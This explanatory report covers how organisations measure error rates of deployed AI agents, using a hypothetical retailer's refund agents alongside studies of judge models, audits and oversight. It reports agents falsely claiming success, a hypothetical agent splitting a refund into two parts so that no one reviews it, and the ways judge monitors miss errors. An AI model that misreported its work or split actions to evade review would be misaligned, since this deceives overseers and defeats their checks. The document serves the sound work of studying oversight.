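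Easy tests make this worse because scores bunch together and chance explains more of the remaining differences. This happened as the airport's average detection rate approached and passed 90%. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 tests in the last six months of the study, up from 93 in the first six. Screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images before scores get that high. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already called for pooled data and a large library of items representative of real threats.

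Planted tests are also usually easier than real cases. The airport sent auditors through its checkpoints with real prohibited items in their bags, and screeners found 79% of the items, a lower rate than for projected images. Screeners who did well on projected images were also more likely to pass these covert tests. Planted tests therefore work better for comparing people or following a trend than for estimating exactly how many real mistakes get through. The retailer could run a covert test by having an auditor pose as a customer and make a false damage claim through the ordinary chat. That would also test whether the agent proposes the payment.

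Testing people changes how they work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and 10% of the images contained a T. Adding 50 tests with feedback to 250 ordinary images improved detection in the ordinary ones. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the tests. If all the retailer's tests involve wrong amounts, staff may get better at checking amounts but still miss faked photographs. The measured catch rate would then overstate the share of all the retailer's mistakes that staff catch.

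Tests can lead reviewers to raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms, although Becker and colleagues found no such increase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. The retailer might therefore do as well by paying for a second reviewer on its largest claims.

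The false rejection rate is easier to measure because the retailer's staff reject only 60 decisions a day, few enough for an auditor to recheck them all. If 20 of those 60 were correct, and about 950 of the 1,000 reviewed decisions were correct, f is about 2.1%.

### Interruptions and disengagements

Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new ones to let the agent run without approving each action, and to interrupt it when something looks wrong. As users start working this way, the approval rate no longer includes their decisions, and the interruption rate becomes the only measure of what they think of the agent's actions.

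The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets Anthropic's figures more cautiously, noting that experienced users intervene only slightly more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The comparison also depends on how long the turns are. If experienced users' turns last twice as long, they interrupt 4.5 times in the time new users take to interrupt 5 times. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, which gives people fewer occasions to judge its work.

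California collected an interruption rate for self-driving cars long before anyone did so for AI agents. Since 2014 it has required companies testing these cars to report disengagements, when a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Cars with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The department says in the release that it did not design the reports for comparing companies, although people often used them that way.

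The companies objected that disengagement counts mixed different kinds of events. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, said its drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other motorists. 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates interventions that keep the car from crashing or breaking the law from those in which the driver only fears a problem. In the terms used for agents, a takeover that stops a real mistake is a catch, and an unnecessary one is a false rejection. A company that tells its drivers to be careful may therefore report more disengagements than one with worse software and bolder drivers.

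Vogt also argued that companies were choosing easier roads to keep their numbers down. *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road*, by the law firm Fenwick, makes a similar complaint and adds that the metric favours road tests over more informative simulations. The incentive is real, even though the companies describing it had an interest in discrediting a number that could embarrass them. The retailer could similarly raise its approval rate by sending staff easier cases.

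Companies also did not have to report disengagements once their cars moved from testing to commercial service. Reported test mileage fell from 9.1 million miles in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* suggests that Waymo's move to commercial service was the likely reason. Similarly, agents' decisions no longer count towards the human approval rate when an organisation starts approving them automatically.

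California has abandoned the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old rule covered precautionary and routine takeovers and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules, adopted in April 2026, focus on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A driver's takeover still counts if it responds to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably.

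The retailer can keep its approval rate and still learn from this. Vogt wanted more qualitative analysis, such as reviews of raw video, according to Claims Journal (2020). For refunds, the retailer would ask staff to record whether they rejected or interrupted a refund because the amount was wrong, because evidence was missing, or because they wanted to be careful. Auditors could then check the first two reasons against the order.

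### Using approvals alongside a catch rate

The approval rate takes almost no extra work to produce, because reviewers' verdicts are already in the log, and it is available quickly. A reviewer gave a verdict on the £180 coffee-machine refund 17 minutes after the agent proposed it, while the auditor's correction came three days later. If the courier changes its delivery records at noon and staff start rejecting 30 of every 100 damage claims instead of 6, the retailer can see the change that afternoon. A similar rise might come from a new reviewer or a batch of unusual claims, but engineers can examine the rejected proposals to look for the cause.

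A sudden rise in the approval rate deserves the same attention. Planted tests are too few to reveal within an hour that reviewers have stopped checking, but the log also records how long each review took. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, people took an average of 2.8 seconds to answer correctly that no target was present, and 3.0 seconds after the researchers added tests with feedback. A reviewer who approves damage claims in two seconds each probably hasn't opened the photographs. Review times vary with experience and the difficulty of the case, so short ones are a reason to look more closely at someone's work rather than proof of carelessness.

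The retailer can also use planted tests and rechecked rejections to estimate how many mistakes its staff approved. Suppose 40 of the day's 60 rejections turn out to be real mistakes, and planted tests put the catch rate at 80%. The 40 are then about 80% of all the mistakes, so the 1,000 reviewed decisions contained about 50 mistakes, and staff approved about 10 of them. If the catch rate comes from only 100 planted tests, its confidence interval is 71% to 87%, which gives a range of 6 to 16 approved mistakes, before allowing for chance variation in the 40. If the catch rate were 13.6%, the same 40 rejections would imply 294 mistakes, of which staff approved 254.

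This calculation assumes that staff catch planted and real mistakes equally often. If the planted ones are easier to catch, staff are missing more real mistakes than calculated. The calculation also covers only the 1,000 decisions that staff review, so the retailer needs an audit sample for the other 9,000.

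## Estimating the error rate

The retailer can't tell directly from its logs how many of its 10,000 daily decisions are wrong. Someone has to define a wrong decision, check a sample against that definition and estimate the rate for the rest. Suppose that, unknown to the retailer, 360 of the day's decisions are wrong (160 on refunds and 200 on damage claims), which makes the true error rate 3.6%.

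### What counts as an error

A refund for a returned coffee machine can go wrong in several ways.

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Technical failure | The payment tool fails, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way |
| Breach of policy | The agent pays a refund after the 30-day return period has ended |
| Wrong outcome | The agent pays £180, although the customer used a discount code and paid only £150 |
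| Right outcome by a forbidden route | The agent pays the correct £150 in two parts of £75, so that no one reviews it |

Technical failures are easy to miss in a transcript, because the agent may still report success in its last message. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, a study of 9,876 attempts at simulated customer-service tasks by agents from eight model families. In 45% of the failed airline attempts and 47% of the failed retail attempts, the agent ended by claiming to have done something it had not. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The retailer's auditors therefore need to check the payment system as well as the chat.

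Errors are harder to find when the agent breaks a rule but reaches the correct outcome. Advani describes work by Cao and colleagues, who found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a similar benchmark. Paying a correct refund in two parts costs the retailer nothing extra, but the same method would get a fraudulent refund past the staff. The retailer should count the split refund as an error and label its type, so that managers can calculate the error rate with and without such cases.

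The scoring standard can affect the measured error rate more than the choice of agent does. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored the same 306 attempts by an agent running on Gemini 2.0 Flash against two standards. Accuracy was 63.4% under a simple text match, which looked for words from a reference text in the agent's answer. It was 5.6% under Gurram's own software, which checked whether the agent called the right tools with the right parameters, left the right records behind and reported values that the tools had returned. In 94% of the attempts the agent had run no tool, but its answers named the right city or meeting, which was enough for the text match. The gap is unusually large because the test software allowed the model to write its final answer before any tool ran.

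### Severity

An error's type is what went wrong, and its severity is how much harm it could do. Suppose all 360 of the retailer's daily errors involve less than £50. A new version makes only 300 such errors a day, but it also sends one customer's bank details to a stranger. The error rate falls from 3.6% to 3.0%, so a dashboard would show an improvement despite the more severe error.

A weighted score doesn't solve this. If the retailer counts a severe error as 50 small ones, the new version scores 350 and the old one 360, so the new version still looks better. Severe errors need their own count, and someone should investigate each one. Auditors should also grade a decision by the harm it would have done if carried out, even if a reviewer stopped it.

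*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one test conversation, the customer fills a cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. A plain error count would give mishandling that request the same weight as answering in the wrong language.

### Errors that come to light by themselves

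Waiting for complaints is the easiest way to find errors, but it can miss most of them. Of the retailer's 360 wrong decisions, 180 are wrongful refusals and 180 are wrongful payments. If half of the wrongly refused customers complain and nobody reports a wrongful payment, the retailer will hear about 90 errors and measure an error rate of 0.9%, a quarter of the true rate.

The complaint rate can also fall while the true error rate rises. Suppose a more generous version of the agent cuts wrongful refusals from 180 to 80 but raises wrongful payments from 180 to 380. Complaints drop from 90 to 40 a day, while the true error rate rises from 3.6% to 4.6%.

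Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of pretrial release, where a court can see whether a released defendant fails to appear but not whether a detained defendant would have appeared. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical researchers have long known of a similar problem, verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the definitive diagnostic test.

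Refused damage claims pose the same problem as the detained defendants. If an agent refuses a claim for a broken kettle, nobody inspects the kettle, so the retailer never learns whether the claim was genuine. Analysts sometimes try to correct such data by giving extra weight to the rarer kinds of labelled case. That works only if every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label, an assumption that *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) considers rarely reasonable. If the agents refuse every claim without a photograph and none of those customers complains, reweighting the complaints cannot show how many of those claims were genuine.

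A random audit would include some of these refused claims, but the auditors would still need the missing facts. They may have to ask the customer for a photograph or arrange to collect the kettle.

### Drawing an audit sample

The auditors start from the full list of decision identifiers, including proposals that staff rejected and excluding test cases. A simple random sample of 600 would contain only about 120 damage claims, since claims make up a fifth of the decisions. The retailer wants a usable error rate for claims too, so software draws 300 refunds and 300 claims at random from separate lists.

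The audit screen should hide any earlier verdict, whether it came from staff or software. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, acknowledges that displaying a judge model's verdict on its labelling form pulls people's labels towards the judge. The same could happen to an auditor who sees that a colleague has already approved a refund.

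Two assessors then mark each decision independently, and a third person settles any disagreements. The share of cases on which they agree looks high when errors are rare, because two people who mark nearly everything correct will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement between annotators and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When two annotators labelled 80 of a coffee brand's test conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%, but would have agreed on about 74% by chance, so kappa was only 0.61. Zhang and colleagues report that in 7 of the 8 disagreements, one annotator had missed a defect. A single annotator is therefore likely to undercount defects.

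Assessors can agree with each other and still be wrong. In Gurram's study, three annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, but their majority verdict differed from the checking software's on 18 of the attempts that the software could score. Gurram reran the tools to find the correct values, which supported the software in 16 cases and the annotators in none; the other two were unclear. The annotators had worked from task descriptions that didn't contain the answers. The retailer's assessors would make similar mistakes if they saw the chat but not the receipt.

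Finally, the auditors weight the results by volume. Suppose they find 6 wrong refunds (2% of 300) and 30 wrong claims (10% of 300). Dividing all 36 errors by 600 gives 6%, which would be the error rate of a fleet that handled as many claims as refunds. The retailer's fleet handles four refunds for every claim:

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

### Intervals for rare errors

The usual textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare errors. With 1 error in 300 it runs from −0.3% to 1.0%, and with no errors it shrinks to exactly zero, as if the auditors had proved the agents perfect. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For an observed rate p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

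[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Errors found in 300 | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.9% to 4.3% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

The last row can be approximated with the rule of three. If auditors find no errors in n decisions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, if 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so finding no errors in 300 decisions still allows an error rate of about 1%. The Wilson limit is slightly higher because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above the interval.

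This matters most for severe errors. If auditors find no severe errors in 300 decisions drawn from the whole fleet, the fleet could still be making up to 100 a day in its 10,000 daily decisions. To lower that limit to 10 a day, the auditors would need to find none in about 3,000 decisions.

The weighted error rate is 3.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.2% to 5.0%. The auditors calculate this interval by combining the uncertainty of the two samples, again weighted by volume.

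The interval assumes that the auditors chose the sample size in advance. If they check after every few cases and stop once the result looks clear, each extra look is another chance to stop on a fluke. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) simulated 200 audits, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every case, up to 3,000 cases. The interval contained the true rate at every look in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for continuous checking, did so in 99.5%.

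Errors that share a cause also make an ordinary interval too narrow. If one corrupted courier file leads to 20 wrong claims, the auditors have evidence of only one fault. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on groups of related tasks. Treating the tasks as independent produced a false difference between agents in 18.8% of runs, compared with 3.5% when the analysis kept each group together.

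### Correcting a judge model's count

A judge model can mark all 10,000 decisions for far less than people would cost. But it makes its own mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong decisions that it flags, equivalent to a human reviewer's catch rate. Its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the day's results look like this:

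| | Flagged by the judge | Passed by the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 288 | 72 | 360 |
| Correct decisions | 289 | 9,351 | 9,640 |
| Total | 577 | 9,423 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 5.8% of decisions, although only 3.6% of all decisions are wrong. It misses a fifth of the errors but also flags 3% of correct decisions. Because most decisions are correct, these false alarms outnumber the missed errors. About half of the flagged decisions are correct.

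The Rogan–Gladen formula, which its authors published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, corrects the total:

True rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retailer, the estimated error rate is (0.0577 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1), or 3.6%. The same equation turns a human approval rate into an error rate, but here the judge takes the place of the staff. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for judge models and adds a confidence interval that covers uncertainty about both the judge and the agents.

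That second uncertainty is large when errors are rare. The retailer would calculate an error rate of 4.8% if it believed the specificity was 0.98, but 2.3% if it believed it was 0.96. Getting the sensitivity wrong by ten points changes the estimate less, giving 4.1% at 0.70 and 3.2% at 0.90. Most of the human labels used to measure the judge should therefore go to correct decisions. Under a rule that Lee and colleagues derive for dividing the labels, the retailer would label about six correct decisions for every wrong one.

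Small calibration sets can make the correction useless. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 94 labelled pairs to estimate the specificity of a model that matches similar peer-review comments. The model got 91 right, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.91 to 0.99. With that much uncertainty about specificity, the retailer's corrected error rate could be anywhere from below zero to about 6%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the study of product recommendations, used only three labels for one specificity estimate, and three of its four corrected rates were negative.

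Using a judge model may not reduce the human labeling needed, even when its accuracy has been measured well. Lee and colleagues compared two ways to use the same human labels: measuring a judge and correcting its verdicts, or estimating the rate from the labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, none of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than the one from labels alone. A judge is most likely to improve precision when about half of the answers are right, which is far from the retailer's situation.

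### What judge models miss

The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because a flagged share of zero makes the formula give an error rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is. In one batch of 100 test conversations with the coffee brand's ordering agent, the automatic quality gate reported no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

The judge model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the judge could score only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use these scores and reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Zhang and colleagues chose test conversations with many defects of the kinds the gate missed, so the gate would probably have done better on live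 traffic. The case still shows why a retailer should measure the output that triggers action, not just the model behind it.

Other judges read the transcript but rely on it too heavily. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on false success. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success, so guessing would score 0.5. Confident closing messages biased the judges toward success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may do better.

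Newer judge models still miss many errors when they can't run tests. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) gave judge models 250 software issues and the fixes that 35 coding agents had proposed, then compared the verdicts with the projects' own test results. For the typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of failed fixes, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each accepted about 66%. The tests are imperfect, but their flaws are unlikely to explain gaps this large.

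A judge's accuracy also depends on what it is judging, which an average doesn't show. GPT-6 Sol accepted between 2% and 69% of failed fixes, depending on which agent had written them. On the same issues, the judges were more likely to accept failures from better agents, with a correlation of about 0.8 between an agent's success rate and the acceptance of its failures. Li calls this only an association. If it holds elsewhere, a better refunds agent will make fewer but more convincing errors, and the judge's sensitivity will fall.

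Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web agents that found a similar pattern by run length. Three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but 18% to 48% among the longest. Agreement with human labels also depends on the prompt. Gurram found that it ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 combinations of judge model and prompt.

Such changes can badly distort the estimated error rate because the Rogan–Gladen formula magnifies them. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent writes longer explanations that confuse the judge, lowering the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.94. The agent is still wrong 3.6% of the time, but the judge now flags 8.7% of decisions. If the formula still uses the old specificity, it gives an error rate of 7.4%, about twice the true rate.

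The amplification depends on the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, known as Youden's J. The retailer's judge has a J of 0.77, so each point of mismatch adds about 1.3 points. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much lower values on biology exam questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. At 0.09, each point of mismatch would add about 11 points. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting a corrected rate.

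In Li's tests on real agents, estimates of the difference between an old and a new version were off by an average of 3.8 points when they used the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting the new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error to 19.5 points. Many teams rerun the judge on a fixed set of labelled outputs to check that nothing has changed. Li points out that this detects changes in the judge but can't detect that a new agent's outputs are harder to judge.

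### Combining a judge with an audit

The remedy is to keep auditing current decisions and use the judge to make the estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the share of all decisions that the judge marks as errors and subtracts the amount by which the judge overstates the error rate in the audit sample.

Suppose the judge flags 5.8% of the day's 10,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 600 of those decisions, it flags 38 (6.3%), while auditors find that 24 are wrong (4.0%). The judge overstates the error rate by 2.3 points in the sample, so the estimate for the whole day is about 3.5%. The auditors measure the judge's bias on the same day's work, so the estimate doesn't assume that the judge's error rates are the same as last month.

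This basic version gives the judge full weight even if its verdicts are poor. A refinement, PPI++, begins with the auditors' rate and makes a partial adjustment, in the form given by Fiedler:

Estimate = audited rate + λ × (judge's rate on all decisions − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the auditors'. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the basic formula. The best value for the retailer's judge is about 0.5. The sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of flagged decisions than the whole day, so the estimate drops from 4.0% to 3.7%.

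The auditors can further improve the estimate by checking a larger share of the flagged decisions than of the others. Suppose they check one in four of the 577 flagged decisions and one in 20 of the 9,423 others, 615 in all, and find 72 errors among the flagged decisions and 4 among the rest. Each flagged error represents an estimated 4 errors and each of the others represents 20, which gives a total of 368 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 3.7%. Without this weighting, the 76 errors in 615 decisions would suggest a rate of 12%.

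The table compares these methods for the retailer's judge, with about 600 human labels each and a true error rate of 3.6%.

| Method | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.0 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | ±1.6 points |
| Audit alone | ±1.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 points |
| More audits of flagged decisions, with weights | ±0.9 points |

The last margin is the least certain because it depends on the few errors that auditors find among decisions the judge passed. One more or one fewer such error would move the estimate by 0.2 points.

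Published results show gains of a similar size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested a judge whose raw rate was off by about 13 points. Combining the judge with human labels removed the bias and gave 90% intervals 16% to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone. When Li compared two versions of a coding agent using 80 labelled tasks, the judge narrowed the interval by only 5%.

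With these methods, a bad judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people choose the audited decisions at random, with known probabilities. In four-agent simulations by Ameur and colleagues, correcting with fixed error rates produced success rates that were off by as much as 24.5 points, while methods based on random audits stayed within 0.3 points on average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated several judges that failed together on 8% of cases, and its intervals remained valid.

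### Delayed outcomes

Some errors can't be found on the day they happen. A customer may wait two weeks before complaining about a refusal, and a bank may take months to reverse a payment. Recent decisions therefore seem more accurate than older ones, because there has been less time to find their errors.

Suppose the retailer makes 70,000 decisions a week and eventually receives complaints about 630 of them, or 0.9%. Of these complaints, 40% arrive within a week of the decision, 70% within two weeks, 90% within three and all within four.

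| Age of the decisions | Complaints so far | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 630 | 0.90% |
| 3 weeks | 567 | 0.81% |
| 2 weeks | 441 | 0.63% |
| 1 week | 252 | 0.36% |

On a chart, the agents appear to have cut their errors by more than half in a month, although nothing has changed. The retailer can avoid this by allowing the same amount of time for complaints about each week's decisions, for instance by counting only those that arrive within seven days of each decision. It should also record each complaint under the date of the decision, not the date of the complaint, because errors made in March could otherwise be counted in April.

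The retailer can estimate the final total sooner by dividing the complaints so far by the share that normally arrives in that time. If 40% normally arrive in the first week, 252 complaints in that week give an estimate of 630. This works only while customers complain at their usual speed. If a new button in the app raises the first-week share to 60%, 378 of the 630 complaints will arrive that week, and dividing by 0.4 will give 945, which is 50% too high.

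Audits have the same problem when they depend on facts that arrive late. Suppose 30 of the 300 sampled damage claims are still waiting for the courier's report, and 18 of the other 270 are wrong. Leaving out the unfinished cases gives an error rate of 6.7%. But disputed claims take longer to settle, and if 12 of the 30 are wrong, the rate is 10%. Until the reports arrive, the auditors can give a range for their sample, from 6% if all 30 are correct to 16% if all 30 are wrong. Because each late result has its own dated entry in the log, anyone who recalculates September's error rate in November can see why it has risen.

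## Comparing decision types

The retailer's overall error rate of 3.6% combines 2% on refunds with 10% on damage claims. A manager who sees only the combined rate can't tell which work needs attention, and the rate can rise just because customers send more damage claims. Splitting decisions into types solves both problems, but only if the types stay the same and each one contains enough decisions to measure.

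### Drawing up the types

Decisions of the same type should be about equally hard to get right and need the same response when they go wrong. The retailer can first group decisions by task, since judging a photograph of a cracked kettle takes different skills from checking a return date. It can then divide each group by stakes (how much a mistake could cost), by reversibility (whether anyone can undo the decision) and by whether staff must review the decision before the agent acts.

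Applying every criterion to every task would create too many types, so the retailer divides its work only where the difference matters.

| Decision type | Decisions a day | Easy to reverse? | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, smaller | 7,600 | No | No |
| Refund, larger | 400 | No | Yes |
| Damage claim, smaller | 1,400 | No | No |
| Damage claim, larger, store credit | 200 | Yes | Yes |
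| Damage claim, larger, bank payment | 400 | No | Yes |

The retailer can cancel store credit until the customer spends it, but it would have to ask the customer to return a bank payment. If it ever relaxes its reviews of larger claims, it should start with those for store credit.

The software should assign each decision a type from facts known before the agent decides, such as the amount the customer asks for. If it used the amount the agent proposes, an agent that started to underpay customers would move some larger refunds into the type for smaller refunds. Outcomes such as "refused" need a separate field for the same reason.

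### How categories go wrong

A category that is too broad can hide a change in the mix of cases. The 2,000 daily damage claims might include 1,500 for visible damage, of which the agents get 6% wrong, and 500 for hidden faults such as a laptop that won't switch on, of which they get 22% wrong. That is 200 errors in total, or 10%. If the retailer starts selling more electronics and the claims split evenly between the two kinds, the error rate rises to 14%, even though the agents handle each kind as well as before.

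Categories that are too fine leave too few decisions in each to measure its error rate reliably. If the retailer divided its claims into 60 product groups, an audit of 300 claims would cover about five in each. A single error among five claims would raise a group's measured error rate from 0% to 20%.

Changing the boundary between decision types midway can make every type look worse at once. Suppose the 400 larger refunds contain 26 mistakes, with 6 among the 150 refunds between £100 and £150 and 20 among the 250 above £150. If the retailer then moves the boundary from £100 to £150, the error rate for larger refunds rises from 6.5% to 8.0% because they lose their easier cases. The rate for smaller refunds also rises, from 1.76% to 1.81%, because they gain cases that are harder than their average. Medical researchers call this stage migration, because it happens when doctors redefine the stages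 of a disease. The retailer can avoid the problem by recalculating past rates with the new boundary, since its log contains the refund amounts.

A similar change affected AIDev, a dataset of pull requests written by AI coding agents on GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which someone can merge (accept) or close. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced the dataset in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* and used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to sort pull requests in popular projects into 11 task types. A later release dropped the table of task types, so Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, assigned types from prefixes and keywords in the pull requests' titles.

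The two methods give very different results. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the model's labels and counted 2,356 test-related requests among 33,596 (7.0%). Yu and colleagues used keywords and counted 1,062 among 71,677 (1.5%). The share of requests classed as "other" was 0.1% with the model's labels and 30% with keywords. A chart that joined the two series would suggest that coding agents had largely stopped writing tests.

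Letting the agent choose the decision type causes a different problem, because an agent that misreads a difficult case may also assign it the wrong type. If the retailer's agents labelled 200 of the hardest damage claims as refunds, and 60 of those decisions were wrong, the measured error rate would fall from 10% to 7.8% for claims and rise from 2% to 2.7% for refunds. Some of the mislabelled claims might also go unreviewed, since the retailer has different limits for refunds and claims.

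People mislabel their own work too. *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) examined software changes that developers had labelled as documentation. Some of the files looked like documentation but contained instructions for an agent, so editing them changed what the agent did. The study used a model to relabel the changes based on their content.

The retailer could similarly assign types with a fixed rule or a separate model, and have people check a sample. *On the Adoption of AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers Android and iOS projects, used GPT-5 to suggest categories from the titles of pull requests. Two researchers settled on 13 categories, GPT-5 applied them to the pull requests, and the researchers independently checked 284 of its labels. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.877 measures agreement between the two researchers, not GPT-5's accuracy.

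### When every type improves but the total gets worse

The retailer replaces version 1 of its agent with version 2 around the time it switches to a cheaper courier. More parcels arrive broken, and damage claims triple.

| | Version 1: decisions | Version 1: errors | Version 2: decisions | Version 2: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 8,000 | 160 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 60 (1.5%) |
| Damage claims | 2,000 | 200 (10.0%) | 6,000 | 540 (9.0%) |
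| Total | 10,000 | 360 (3.6%) | 10,000 | 600 (6.0%) |

Version 2 is better at both tasks, but the overall error rate rises from 3.6% to 6.0%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group reverses in the combined data. It happens here because damage claims are harder and version 2 handles far more of them. A change in the proportions of decision types is called a mix shift.

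Standardisation removes the effect of the mix shift by applying both versions' error rates to the same mix. On version 1's mix of 80% refunds and 20% claims, version 2's error rate would be:

0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 9% = 3.0%

Version 2's error rate is therefore 0.6 percentage points lower than version 1's on the old mix. On the new mix, version 1 would have had an error rate of 6.8%, so version 2's is 0.8 points lower. The size of the improvement depends on which mix the retailer uses for the comparison.

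The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 that avoids this choice by using averages. It splits the change in the overall rate into two parts, each added up over all the types:

Mix effect = (new share − old share) × average of the old and new error rates

Rate effect = (new error rate − old error rate) × average of the old and new shares

| | Mix effect | Rate effect |
|---|---|---|
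| Refunds | −0.4 × 1.75% = −0.7 points | −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3 points |
| Damage claims | +0.4 × 9.5% = +3.8 points | −1.0 × 0.4 = −0.4 points |
| Total | +3.1 points | −0.7 points |

The two totals add up to the rise of 2.4 points. The change in mix added 3.1 points, and the better agent removed 0.7.

Engineers should use the standardised rate to judge whether version 2 is better. But the retailer's customers still receive 600 wrong decisions a day instead of 360, so managers planning for complaints and reviews need the actual rate of 6.0%.

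Standardisation is less helpful when a version improves on one type and gets worse on another. If version 3 got 1% of refunds and 13% of claims wrong, its error rate would be 3.4% on the old mix, better than version 1's 3.6%, but 8.2% on the new mix, worse than version 1's 6.8%. In such cases the retailer should look at each type separately.

Kitagawa's method also doesn't show why the mix changed. If version 2 had handed thousands of simple refunds to staff, the agent would have caused part of the mix effect. Randomly assigning work to the two versions would have given them similar mixes from the start.

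AIDev contains a real example of the paradox. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, compared pull requests with and without a line crediting a co-author, which they took as a sign of human involvement. For four of the five coding agents, developers merged requests with the line more often than those without it. For GitHub Copilot, the rates were 47.4% with the line and 6.2% without. But across all five agents combined, the rates were 53.8% with the line and 79.8% without, which makes human involvement look harmful.

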